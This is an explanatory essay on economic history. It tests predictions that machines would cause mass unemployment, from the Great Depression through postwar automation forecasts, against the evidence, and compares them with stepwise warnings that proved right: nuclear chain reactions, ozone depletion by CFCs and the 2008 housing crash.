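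The Works Progress Administration, which gave public jobs to the unemployed, tried to measure the problem by setting up a National Research Project on industrial techniques and re-employment. Kaplan (1937), in *The Research Program of the National Research Project*, presented the project's plans at a meeting where other speakers discussed coal-loading machines in West Virginia, farm labour and the railways. Weintraub and Posner (1937), in *Unemployment and increasing productivity*, examined the link between the two for a wider government report on technological trends.

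Government economists never agreed on whether machines were to blame for unemployment during the Depression. Mokyr and colleagues quote Ewan Clague, later the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who predicted in 1935 that machines would keep displacing workers faster than industry reabsorbed them. They also quote Edna Lonigan of the Department of Labor, who wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines".

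### How demand collapsed

| Year | Unemployment | State of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2% | Peak of the boom |
| Winter 1932–33 | At least 25% | Banking collapse |
| 1937 | 14.3% | Partial recovery, then relapse |
| 1940 | 14.6% | Recovery from the relapse |
| 1941 | 9.9% | Rearmament begins |
| 1948 | 3.8% | Peacetime boom |

Most economists now explain the collapse mainly by money and banking. In 1928 and 1929 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates to restrain stock speculation. The economy was already weakening when the stock market crashed in October 1929. Waves of bank failures began in late 1930. Frightened depositors withdrew their cash and kept it at home, and the surviving banks cut their lending to meet withdrawals. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), found that the money supply fell by about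 a third between 1929 and 1933, and they blamed the Federal Reserve for allowing it.

Lower prices could revive demand in the imaginary town with one employer, but in the 1930s they made things worse because people owed fixed sums of money. A farmer who had borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for a dollar a bushel owed the value of 1,000 bushels. When the price fell to 50 cents, he owed the value of 2,000. The economist Irving Fisher argued in 1933 that debtors pushed prices down further by selling goods and cutting spending to pay off their loans, which made their remaining debts harder to repay. The gold standard, which fixed the value of currencies in gold, spread the slump between countries because central banks had to keep money tight to protect their reserves. Countries that abandoned the gold standard early generally recovered early.

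The last three steps of the demand-collapse argument held for a time during the Depression. Money went unspent, lower prices did not restore sales, and policy failed to help. But the hoarders were mostly frightened depositors and banks, whose fear had little to do with profits from machinery. Mill had described this kind of panic a century earlier.

### Telling machines from money

Mass unemployment fits either explanation, but its timing helps tell them apart. Unemployment rose from 3.2% to about 25% in less than four years, while firms bought far less equipment than before because they could not sell what their existing equipment made. The economy's turning points also closely follow changes in money and spending. Recovery began in the spring of 1933, when President Roosevelt reopened the sound banks and took the dollar off gold. In 1937 the government tried to balance its budget and the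 Federal Reserve tightened policy, and the economy turned down at once, as Reviving Growth Keynesianism's *Introducing An Economic Program for American Democracy* (2020) recounts.

Productivity figures are further evidence that machines did not take the jobs. If they had, fewer workers would have been making the same goods, at least until falling wages began to hurt sales. Ohanian (2001), in *Why Did Productivity Fall So Much During the Great Depression?*, finds that output per adult fell by more than 30% between 1929 and 1933. Hours worked per adult fell by about 27%, according to a passage by Cole and Ohanian in Marginal Revolution's *Cole and Ohanian ask a good question about the Great Depression* (2011). Together these figures imply that output per hour fell by around 4%. Machines had not replaced the missing workers' output, which was lost.

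The productivity figures are uncertain. Ohanian reports an 18% fall in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined), but in *Mismeasurement of TFP and the Myth of Productivity Shocks*, Mathy (2020) argues that measurement error may explain such swings. In *Labor productivity during the Great Depression*, Bordo and Evans (1995) find that output per worker rose in several manufacturing industries. They see this as a sign of falling demand, since a firm that lays off workers but keeps its equipment has more equipment per remaining worker. The same rise could also support the machinery account, but productivity across the whole economy did not grow nearly fast enough to explain the loss of a quarter of all jobs.

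Productivity grew quickly from 1929 to 1941. Field calculates that total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming rose by 2.31% a year, compared with 2.02% in the 1920s. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, credits the spread of electric power in factories, a large increase in industrial research, and new roads, bridges and dams. Unemployment fell by more than half between early 1933 and 1941, though it should have kept rising if technical progress had been its main cause. This evidence concerns technology in general more than machinery, because much of the productivity gain came from better organisation and the private capital stock barely grew.

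The 1940s provide a direct test of the claim that the machines of 1929 had left millions of workers permanently surplus. If they had, the larger and better stock of machines in 1948 should have left even more. Military spending rose from $6.3 billion in 1941 to $80.5 billion in 1945, and by mid-1943 factories were short of labour. Wartime employment is weak evidence on its own, since the armed forces had taken 12.1 million people by 1945. Employment in 1948 is much better evidence. During the war the government had paid for new plants and machine tools to make aircraft, aluminium and synthetic rubber, and it later sold many of them to private firms. Most of the soldiers had come home by 1948, yet unemployment was 3.8%.

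### What machines did contribute

One of the Technocrats' predictions held up despite their bad statistics. In 1932 they said that if factories returned to their 1929 production, half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would still have no work. Total US output passed its 1929 level around 1936, but unemployment in 1937 was still 14.3%, or between seven and eight million people.

Some of that was due to population growth, because the labour force had grown by about five million since 1929, but productivity mattered too. Field said in an interview on History News Network that the economy produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929, with virtually no increase in hours worked. Sales therefore had to rise by almost 40% just to keep total hours the same. Cole and Ohanian similarly attribute most of the recovery after 1933 to higher productivity. In 1939 hours per adult were still about 21% below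 their 1929 level.

Mechanisation also made the slump harder on particular groups. Tractors helped push farm workers into cities, where factories might have hired them in better times. Slichter argued in 1932 that wages adjusted slowly when machines became cheaper, so employers had a growing reason to save on labour. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in 1939, claiming that "cyclical unemployment is technological unemployment" because waves of innovation drive booms and slumps. But he counted reorganisation and competition from new kinds of firms as technological change, which makes his claim hard to test. He also thought such unemployment was temporary for the individual worker.

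The best reading of this evidence is that technical progress slowed the return to work after a collapse it had not caused. The delay may also have been smaller than the usual figures suggest. In *Three-And-A-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, the economist Michael Darby objected that the standard count treats people in government relief jobs as unemployed. Counting them as employed lowers the 1937 unemployment rate to 9.2%. But relief work was a poor substitute for an ordinary job, and the programmes existed because private employers were not hiring. Once spending rose enough, employers hired these people without giving up any machines.

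### Right for the wrong reasons

In 1928 Slichter predicted that machines would cause lasting unemployment while business cycles stayed under control. By 1932 the country had far more unemployment than he had feared, but a business cycle had caused it.

The slump nevertheless seems to have made Slichter surer that machines caused unemployment. Katselidis and colleagues note that in 1929 he had called unemployment "primarily a price phenomenon", but in his 1932 article he treated labour-saving inventions as the fundamental cause. In 1931 Albert Einstein also blamed machines for the distress, according to Pessimists Archive. Yet a banking collapse on this scale would have caused mass unemployment even if machines had displaced no one, so the unemployment was poor evidence against machines. The demand-collapse argument fails at its second and third links, because in the 1920s most displaced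 workers found jobs and total wages rose, though judging it only by outcomes would make the Depression count as a success for it.

The mistake could affect policy too. In 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney proposed a tax on employers who used more automation than average. Such a tax might have slowed some layoffs, but it would have done nothing about a shortage of spending.

Keynes set out his theory of demand shortages in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). If people try to save more than firms want to invest, sales fall and firms cut jobs. Incomes then shrink until people can no longer save the extra amount, and the economy can stay depressed for years. The theory revived Malthus's side of the glut debate and supplied the explanation he had lacked. Machines play no special part in it, because spending can fall short at any level of technology.

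Some of Keynes's followers worried about too little innovation. The American economist Alvin Hansen had sided with Slichter in the early 1930s, but by 1938 he feared that invention and population growth were running out, leaving savers with too little to invest in. The long post-war boom proved him wrong as well. According to a passage from Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate, reproduced on Econlib, Keynesian theory crowded out economists' interest in technological unemployment after 1940. Keynesians accepted that a machine could put a worker out of a job, and that total spending could fall too low. But they denied that such job losses had to depress total spending for long, since a government could make up the missing spending without removing any machines.

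## Predictions of mass unemployment from automation, 1950 to 2013

Before the Second World War, machines mostly replaced muscle, and people still had to watch and adjust them. After the war, engineers began to combine machinery with sensors and electronic computers that could do that work too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 that these new machines would cause mass unemployment. A committee of American writers and activists gave a similar warning in 1964, as did the economist Wassily Leontief in 1983 and the writer Jeremy Rifkin in 1995.

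The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts civilians aged 16 and over as follows:

| Year | People in work | Share of adults in work | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 58.9 million | 56.1% | 5.3% |
| 1960 | 65.8 million | 56.1% | 5.5% |
| 1964 | 69.3 million | 55.7% | 5.2% |
| 1970 | 78.7 million | 57.4% | 4.9% |
| 1983 | 100.8 million | 57.9% | 9.6% |
| 1995 | 124.9 million | 62.9% | 5.6% |
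| 2000 | 136.9 million | 64.4% | 4.0% |
| 2013 | 143.9 million | 58.6% | 7.4% |
| 2023 | 161.0 million | 60.3% | 3.6% |

A history in The American Interest notes that the mood of the mid-century debate followed the economy, with pessimism spreading in slumps. The same is true of later decades. Writers saw far more unemployment in 1983 than in 2000, and in 2013 than in 2023, although machines had improved in between.

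### Wiener and the factory without employees

Norbert Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), predicting that computers would lead to "the factory without employees". The letter is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, and Bailey quotes this central prediction in *Were the Luddites right?*.

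Norbert Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour. He wrote that the resulting unemployment would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He estimated that the new tools would take roughly ten to twenty years to become established, which dates his forecast to between 1960 and 1970.

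Unemployment was 5.5% in 1960 and 4.9% in 1970, and about 20 million more Americans had jobs in 1970 than in 1950. Wiener's gloomiest statements, however, assumed a third world war. According to Time, he reasoned that the armed forces would take so many men that factories would have to automate quickly, and that factories would keep using the machines afterwards because they were cheaper. In a newspaper interview of August 1950, which the blog Afflictor reprints, he spoke of a "decade or more of ruin and despair". The Korean War had begun two months earlier, but it did not become a world war.

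Even without that war, Wiener's argument had a gap at the second link, which says that displaced workers find no comparable work. If a machine can weld for 50 cents an hour, nobody can charge much more for the same welding, but a welder can still earn an ordinary wage driving a bus, as long as no machine drives buses. Wiener's conclusion follows only if machines can do nearly everything, and he did warn that they would not spare white-collar work.

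The first step also happened slowly. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, but most manufacturers thought such machines were costly and unproven. By the mid-1960s the United States had only about 16,000 computers.

In a 1949 essay that went unpublished until the journalist John Markoff wrote about it decades later, Wiener made the narrower claim that the routine factory worker might become "not worth hiring at any price". This was closer to the truth. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that factory workers lost more than a million jobs to the first wave of automation, including 160,000 held by members of Reuther's union. Yet total factory employment rose from about 14 million in 1950 to nearly 18 million in 1970.

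Although Wiener could not easily have known how slowly firms would adopt the new machines, he could have checked the second step of his argument against the low unemployment of 1948, which followed a large wartime increase in machinery.

### Reuther and the robots that buy no cars

The best-known version of the argument that automation will destroy demand is a joke in which Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther round an automated factory in the 1960s. Ford asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars.

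Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations for the website Quote Investigator, reports in *Quote in the News* (2014) that Reuther did claim to have had such a conversation, but in the early 1950s and with an unnamed company official. The earliest evidence O'Toole found comes from a union conference in November 1954, whose proceedings the union published as UAW-CIO's *Automation* (1955). In the mid-1950s *Time* was already calling the exchange folklore. Its version takes place at Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, and the executive makes a wisecrack instead of asking a question. There is good evidence that Reuther told the story, but only his word that the conversation happened. Henry Ford II was probably added to the story later.

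Time's *Automation* reports that Reuther also told Congress about an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. Output would have had to nearly triple to keep all 117 on that line. American car production rose only from about 5.6 million in 1954 to 9.3 million in 1965, so a line like that one needed fewer people. But people still bought the extra cars. Ford had never depended on its own workers for most of its sales, and the country had about 11 million more people working in 1965 than in 1954.

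Time reported that Benjamin Fairless of US Steel answered such warnings with an argument about lower prices, the fifth link. He said a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 at then-current wages would cost more than $65,000, and asked how many jobs Detroit would have at that price. Fairless was right that mechanisation had created the mass market for cars, but this did not prove that the next round of machines would widen it as much. The Detroit Free Press later reported that the industry had outgrown the fears of the 1950s. Henry Ford II told the newspaper that Ford's stamping plants had become less automated since the company built them, because customers wanted more varied cars and production runs were shorter.

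Reuther regarded automation as more of a blessing than a curse and did not think collapse was inevitable. He bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would reduce employers' incentive to replace workers with machines.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about changes in weapons, civil rights and production. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the car worker James Boggs and the student activist Tom Hayden. Most of the memorandum is about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

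The committee set out nearly the whole demand-collapse argument. It said machines could now produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but most people could get income only through a job. Displaced workers had to live on small welfare payments, which made them "crippled consumers". Firms did not produce the goods these people would have bought, so other workers lost their jobs too, and spending fell again.

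The committee expected "no significant job creation" in the private sector in coming years as automation spread to services, and its evidence looked strong. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or higher so far that decade. Among black teenagers it was about 30%. The committee estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count, because many had given up looking, and that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts.

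Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5%. The rate for black and other non-white workers fell from 9.6% to 6.4% over those years, although it was still about twice the white rate. The committee had written that black unemployment could not be expected to fall substantially.

The argument failed at the second and sixth links. According to the memorandum, national output had to rise by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from increasing, and by another $40 billion to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. The committee expected this to become harder every year. But output in current dollars rose by about $58 billion in 1965 and $71 billion in 1966, partly because prices rose. The economy met the committee's target within two years, since the combined increase was $69 billion more than the amount needed to keep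 unemployment steady.

The committee could have partly foreseen this, because Johnson had signed a large tax cut in February 1964, a month before the memorandum. But the members had reason to doubt that the cut would be enough, since five years of weak demand had left them little evidence of what such a policy could do.

They also argued that military and space spending was holding the economy up, and the Vietnam War makes this harder to dismiss. But unemployment had already fallen to 4.4% by July 1965, before most of the war spending began. Later decades provide a better test, because military spending fell from about 9% of national output in 1968 to 3% in 2000, when unemployment was 4.0%.

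### The commission's reply

Congress responded to the same worries by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose 14 members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected both the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make jobs obsolete and the opposite view that technology caused no serious problems.

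Its main argument was arithmetical. To keep unemployment steady, output must grow fast enough to make up for rising productivity and to employ new workers, less any fall in working hours:

required growth in output = growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − fall in hours

The commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9% a year in the coming years. If hours fell by 0.3% a year, output would have to grow by at least 4.4% a year to keep unemployment from rising.

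Either machines or weak demand can cause the gap, so the formula alone cannot identify which is responsible. The commission therefore compared periods. Output grew by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953, and unemployment fell to 2.9%. Growth then slowed to 2.4% a year until 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen to 4.1%. Machines improved throughout, so their progress could not explain why unemployment rose in one period and fell in the next.

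Productivity growth had not suddenly jumped either. Its trend in the private economy since 1947 was 3.2% a year, not far below the rate that had impressed the Ad Hoc Committee. New technology also spread slowly. One of the commission's studies found that even after the Second World War, a discovery typically took 14 years to reach its first commercial use. The commission concluded that most inventions that would matter within ten years were already visible.

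The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress wrote in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it took the lost jobs seriously. The number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left had moved from rural poverty to city slums. The commission recommended public jobs for people whom nobody else would hire and a minimum income for families, similar to the remedy proposed by the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution. Five members, including the union leader Walter Reuther, still complained that the report lacked urgency.

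The commission's side was too confident about policy. One member, the sociologist Daniel Bell, said that full employment was "no problem" for a modern government willing to use its fiscal powers. But in 1975 unemployment averaged 8.5% while prices rose by about 9%, and governments could not easily raise spending without making inflation worse. Automation was an unlikely cause of the unemployment, because productivity growth had slowed sharply after 1973.

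### Leontief and Duchin's projections

Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, which uses a table of what every industry buys from every other. If households want a million more cars, the table shows how much steel the carmakers need, how much coal the steelmakers need, and so on. Multiplying each industry's output by the labour it uses per unit gives the number of workers required.

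In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Leontief and Faye Duchin applied this method to 89 industries and 53 occupations. They specified what Americans would want to buy in 1990 and 2000, then compared how many workers would be needed to produce it under existing technology and under rapid automation. They calculated that with rapid automation, the economy would need over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 and over 20 million fewer in 2000, or 11.7% of the total for 2000. Clerical workers would fall from 17.8% of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000.

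The projected saving of 20 million workers, or 11.7%, implies that the country would have needed roughly 170 million workers in 2000 without further automation and about 150 million with it. Only 137 million people had jobs that year, when unemployment was 4.0%. On these projections, the economy could not have produced the assumed goods without labour-saving machines, so the saving did not imply 20 million unemployed.

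The method also takes demand as given. It can't show whether cheaper goods will sell in larger quantities or whether new products will appear, so it provides no evidence about the fifth link. Leontief and Duchin built the model this way to isolate the effect of technology. Their forecast about office work was partly right. Clerical jobs fell to about 14% of employment in 2000, although the government had changed its job categories by then. They expected managers' share of employment to shrink, but it grew.

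Leontief, who also compared workers with horses, was less careful in public. *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, quotes his 1983 warning that automation would create "massive problems of unemployment and dislocation" over the next 30 to 40 years. By 2023, when the 40 years ended, the United States had 60 million more people in work than in 1983, and unemployment had dropped from 9.6% to 3.6%.

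The second link failed again, and Leontief had good reason to doubt it at the time. Unemployment was high in 1983 mainly because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to stop inflation, and unemployment was already falling when he and Duchin finished their study.

### Rifkin and the end of work

By 1995 computers had reached offices, banks and shops, which made it harder to argue that service jobs would replace lost factory jobs. This was the central point of Rifkin's *The End of Work*. Farm workers had once moved into factories, and factory workers into services, but Rifkin argued that machines were now entering all three sectors at once and that the new "knowledge" jobs would go to a small elite. He calculated that more than 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States were potentially vulnerable to machines, and he expected mass employment in the market economy to disappear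 within a century. He proposed that governments pay people a "social wage" for work in voluntary organisations.

Rifkin's prediction covers a century, so it still has plenty of time to come true, but he also described the trend as already under way. Over the next five years the United States added 12 million jobs, and in 2000 unemployment fell to its lowest level since 1969.

Rifkin was right about factories. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 1995 to 12 million in 2013, though competition from Chinese imports caused part of the loss. Over the same period, employment in private education and health care rose from about 13 million to 21 million. The second step of his argument therefore failed for the country as a whole, but a 50-year-old machinist could rarely become a nurse, and many of the care jobs paid less than factory work.

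The productivity figures available to him were evidence against his account. If computers had been replacing workers across the economy, output per hour should have been rising quickly, but it had grown slowly for two decades. Productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, and unemployment fell.

### What Frey and Osborne measured

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. This is the most quoted number in the modern debate.

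Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations and asked machine-learning researchers whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each one, given enough data. They then took nine ratings from a government database of occupations, covering skills that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained an algorithm to predict the researchers' answers from these ratings and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70%, which they called high risk, employed 47% of American workers. Another 19% of workers were in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

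The 47% is therefore the share of people working in certain occupations, not the share who would lose their jobs or any given worker's chance of losing one. The estimate concerns what machines could technically do, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and public resistance. They also left out any new jobs that might appear.

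They estimated only half of the first link in the demand-collapse argument: whether machines could do the work, but not whether they would do it for less. They did not address the other five links. Many reports nevertheless treated the figure as a forecast of job losses.

By 2023, the United States had 17 million more people in work than in 2013. This does not refute Frey and Osborne, because a job can be automatable while people still do it, and their longer horizon runs to 2033. A stronger objection is that they assessed whole occupations, even though workers in the same occupation often do different tasks. A bookkeeper may also deal with customers, for example. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing and put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9%.

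### What robots did to local jobs and wages

ITIF concludes from this history that labour markets "have always adapted". This fairly describes national employment, but it leaves out what happened in places that depended on the automated jobs.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured the effect of robots on jobs in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Carmakers used far more robots than most industries did, so a zone with many car workers in 1990 was more exposed to robots than one with mostly office workers. Simply comparing zones could mislead, because American carmakers might have bought robots when they were already in trouble. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each zone's exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, which local problems in the United States could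 not have caused.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, compared with less exposed zones. In a zone with 160,000 adults, 100,000 of them in work, 100 extra robots would mean about 620 fewer jobs. Local shops and services also lost customers, so the losses went well beyond the people the robots replaced directly. Wiener's spiral therefore occurred on a local scale. Blue-collar workers and people without a college degree lost the most.

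The national effect was smaller than the local one because other areas gained from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered national employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, for a total loss of about 400,000 jobs. These figures depend on a model of trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local comparison. Even if they are right, a loss of 400,000 jobs over 17 years is small in an economy that added more than 25 million.

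Unemployment statistics also exclude people who stop looking for work, as the Ad Hoc Committee pointed out in 1964. That year about 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one. By 2013 the share had fallen to about 88%. The share of all adults with jobs rose for most of that period because so many women started working. Robots can explain only a small part of the men's withdrawal, which began long before robots were common in factories.

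Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 rich countries in *Robots at Work* (2018) and found that robots raised productivity without clearly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that in Germany, where factories used many more robots per worker than in the United States, new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. German firms mostly kept their existing staff, often in new roles, and hired fewer young people.

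## Stepwise arguments that proved right

Forecasts of mass unemployment failed even though each of their steps looked plausible, but other stepwise arguments proved right. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complains that people who cite failed warnings leave these out. Four such arguments concerned nuclear energy, the ozone layer, American housing credit and working horses. All four are known successes, so they can show what a sound argument looked like before anyone could confirm it, but not how often such arguments succeed.

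### Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and disagreed. According to the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*, he thought of the answer while waiting to cross a road near his hotel. He told the story twice with slightly different details, and historians dispute the exact date.

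Rutherford had been describing experiments with protons. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge, so they repel each other, and an experimenter spends far more energy than he gets back. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge. Szilard's argument went as follows, with the date of each test in brackets:

1. Some element releases energy and at least two neutrons when one neutron hits it. (Fission, December 1938; extra neutrons, 3 March 1939.)
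2. In a large enough mass of that element, the new neutrons hit enough other nuclei to keep the reaction going. (2 December 1942.)
3. The reaction can run fast enough to make a bomb. (16 July 1945.)

The second step depends on k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. If k is 0.9, one reaction leads to ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process stops. If k is 2, the number of reactions doubles each round. After 80 doublings it passes a million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

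In 1933 Szilard had no evidence that any element met the first condition. He applied for a patent anyway in June 1934, which the historian Alex Wellerstein examines on his blog Nuclear Secrecy. In Szilard's main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, which requires a hypothetical particle made of two neutrons. Each reaction would have caused only one more, and the energy released would have been about a hundredth of what fission gives. Szilard also suggested uranium and thorium in a passage he later removed, but he did not expect their nuclei to split.

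Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard as something of a crank before physicists discovered fission. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920. That makes Szilard's physics less eccentric, but he still had not identified an element that could sustain a chain reaction.

Szilard eventually gave up too. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing the metal indium in 1938 and finding that neutrons did not split it. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. According to the Nuclear Museum, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Germany that same day.

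When Szilard heard in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could be split, he realised that the fragments would contain too many neutrons for their charge and should release some. Enrico Fermi, the leading neutron physicist, first said "Nuts!" and then put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not a remote possibility "if it means that we may die of it".

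The test was cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor and rented a gram of radium, which produces slow neutrons when placed inside a block of beryllium. He and Walter Zinn aimed the slow neutrons at uranium and looked for fast ones, which could only come from fission. They detected fast neutrons in one afternoon.

The second step took longer. Experiments in the spring of 1939 showed that uranium surrounded by water emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and the team thought this meant the combination could sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting. Szilard's calculations in July suggested that graphite would work better. The first reactor, built in Chicago from graphite and uranium, sustained a chain reaction in December 1942.

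In 1933 Szilard knew what would follow if a suitable element existed, but he had no reason to think one did. His argument therefore deserved little confidence until December 1938, and much more after 3 March 1939. Alexander recalls the AI researcher Stuart Russell saying that Szilard discovered the secret less than a day after Rutherford had called it impossible, which gives Szilard too much credit.

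### Chlorofluorocarbons and ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Their argument had four steps:

1. CFCs build up because nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. (Measurements from 1971 to 1973.)
2. They drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. (Balloon flights, 1975.)
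3. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up. (Laboratory measurements by 1974; chlorine monoxide detected in the stratosphere in 1976.)
4. The loss of ozone is large enough to matter. (Antarctica, 1985; aircraft flights linking the loss to chlorine, 1987.)

Molina and Rowland had good evidence for the first step before they published. The amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched the total that industry had ever made. The gases barely dissolve in water, so rain does not remove them, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them down. Molina and Rowland calculated that the molecules would last 40 to 150 years, and that even if emissions stopped growing, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level.

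The third step consists of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom. This turns the ozone into ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine able to react with more ozone. The chlorine might instead react with methane, which would stop it from destroying ozone for a while, but Molina and Rowland estimated that in parts of the stratosphere it reacted with ozone up to 10,000 times as fast as with methane.

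Chemists could check most of this in a laboratory, so the argument looked strong early on, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The size of the effect was much less certain. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. By 1984, after new measurements of reaction rates, it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%. A reader that year could reasonably have thought the danger was exaggerated.

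In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases and written that almost nothing was known about chlorine's reactions with particles.

Those reactions turned out to cause the Antarctic hole. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere during the polar winter, and on their surfaces two compounds that normally keep chlorine inactive react and release it as a gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so the second of the two reactions is too slow to explain the ozone loss. Instead, chlorine monoxide molecules join in pairs, and sunlight breaks up the pairs and frees the chlorine again. The 1974 argument identified the right cause but missed part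 of the mechanism, and the missing part made the losses worse.

Governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed to control CFC emissions in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, as Rowland recounted in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987). The protocol at first required governments only to halve production, but later amendments ended almost all of it in rich countries by 1996. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)* (1996), Rowland reported that concentrations of some CFCs had peaked, though he expected large Antarctic ozone losses every spring until the middle of the twenty-first century.

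In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without these controls and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Governments prevented the worst outcome by acting on the warning. Anyone who judged Molina and Rowland only by the state of the ozone layer in 2065 might conclude that they had raised a false alarm.

### Housing credit and consumer spending

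Consumer demand did collapse in 2008 and 2009, in the worst American slump since the Great Depression, and some economists had warned of it. Their argument had nothing to do with machines:

1. House prices have risen much further than rents and incomes can justify. (Visible by 2002.)
2. Prices fall across the country. (From 2006.)
3. Borrowers default, and lenders lose money. (2007.)
4. Frightened lenders cut credit to sound borrowers as well. (From August 2007, and severely from September 2008.)
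5. Households spend less, and firms cut jobs. (2008 and 2009.)

The economist Dean Baker set out much of this argument in August 2002. He pointed out that house prices had risen much faster than rents, and warned that a fall would destroy more than a trillion dollars of household wealth and weaken the economy. Prices then rose for another four years. In September 2006 Nouriel Roubini of New York University told an audience at the International Monetary Fund to expect a housing bust, mortgage defaults and a deep recession. The economist who responded to the talk objected that Roubini had not used a mathematical model.

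Many economists doubted the second step. Ben Bernanke, who would soon chair the Federal Reserve, said in 2005 that the country had never had a nationwide fall in house prices. That had been roughly true since the 1930s, but lenders had never before made so many large loans to people who were unlikely to repay them.

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, concentrated on the fourth step in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He argued that investment managers gained more from high returns than they lost from poor ones, and that investors compared them with their rivals. This encouraged managers to take hidden risks that produced good returns in most years and very bad ones in a few.

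For example, suppose a manager insures others against an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. He collects $3 million a year and must pay $200 million if the event occurs. His payouts average $4 million a year, so he loses an average of $1 million a year. But he has a 90% chance of going five years without a payout, and until he has to make one, he looks like an excellent investor.

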